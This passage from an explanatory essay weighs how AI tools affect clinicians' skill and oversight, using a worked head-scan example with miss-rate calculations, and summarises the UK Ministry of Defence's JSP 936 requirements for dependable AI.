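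Reduced review gives clinicians less practice at the task they are supposed to check. In the colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors' unaided detection rate was about a fifth lower after they began using AI routinely, though this is weak evidence of lost skill. Several practitioners told Bosch and colleagues they had similar worries about software engineering. One said senior engineers became more productive with AI, while juniors, who could not yet judge its output, became less effective. These accounts come from interviews, and the study did not measure any loss of skill.

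In the head-scan hospital, lost skill could matter even while the tool is working. Suppose clinicians under full review come to let through 60% of the tool's misses, up from 40%. The miss rate under full review rises from 2.95% to 3.95%, and with a tenth of bleeds hurried it becomes

0.9 × 3.95% + 0.1 × 5.45% = 4.1%.

The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight, an idea that echoes Bainbridge's irony of automation. This is plausible, but weaker oversight need not mean worse decisions. If a new tool missed only 1% of bleeds, and clinicians caught none of those and still dismissed 1% of its correct flags, the tool and clinicians together would miss about 2% of bleeds, fewer than under full review with the present tool. However, if the new tool failed, the hospital would depend on clinicians who had lost the skill to do its job.

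The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and rules that require overseers to show they can override the system. The hospital could combine the two by giving clinicians archived scans to read unaided each year. It would need about 250 scans showing bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unaided miss rate from 10% to 15%. Mixed with an equal number of clear scans, these would take the department about 25 hours to read. The result would apply only to the department as a whole, because no clinician would read enough scans with bleeds for a reliable individual score.

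### What British defence requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies many of these ideas to everything from office software to weapons. It distinguishes what teams must do from what they should do. Among other things, they must:

- define performance targets for the setting in which the AI will operate, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure
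- state where people are involved and who is accountable, in every agreed context of use
- test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update
- monitor the AI's performance and its surroundings
- withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

The boards of the ministry's main organisations must also make annual statements of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Each organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and every major one has done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

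JSP 936 combines performance targets with a fixed principle of human responsibility. It sets no common failure rate and leaves teams to decide how often to monitor. That flexibility is reasonable for a department that uses AI in both payroll and missile defence, but it makes independent approval of each team's figures important. The Ministry of Defence described the document as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet do what it required were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

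Where AI replaces human decision-making, a team may be able to argue that the AI's risk is no greater than that of the people it replaces. The head-scan tool would pass this comparison, with a miss rate of 5% against the unaided clinician's 10%, but the hurried clinician and the tool together miss 5.45%. Teams can avoid understating the risk by applying the comparison to the person and the AI together. JSP 936 gives them a basis for this because it requires them to involve users in testing, including after software updates.

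JSP 936 recommends that a relevant expert make additional checks on the AI's output when a decision is important or risky. It also recommends that teams identify alternative sources of information wherever an AI advises an operator. The two recommendations work best together, because an expert who sees only the AI's summary is likely to repeat its errors.
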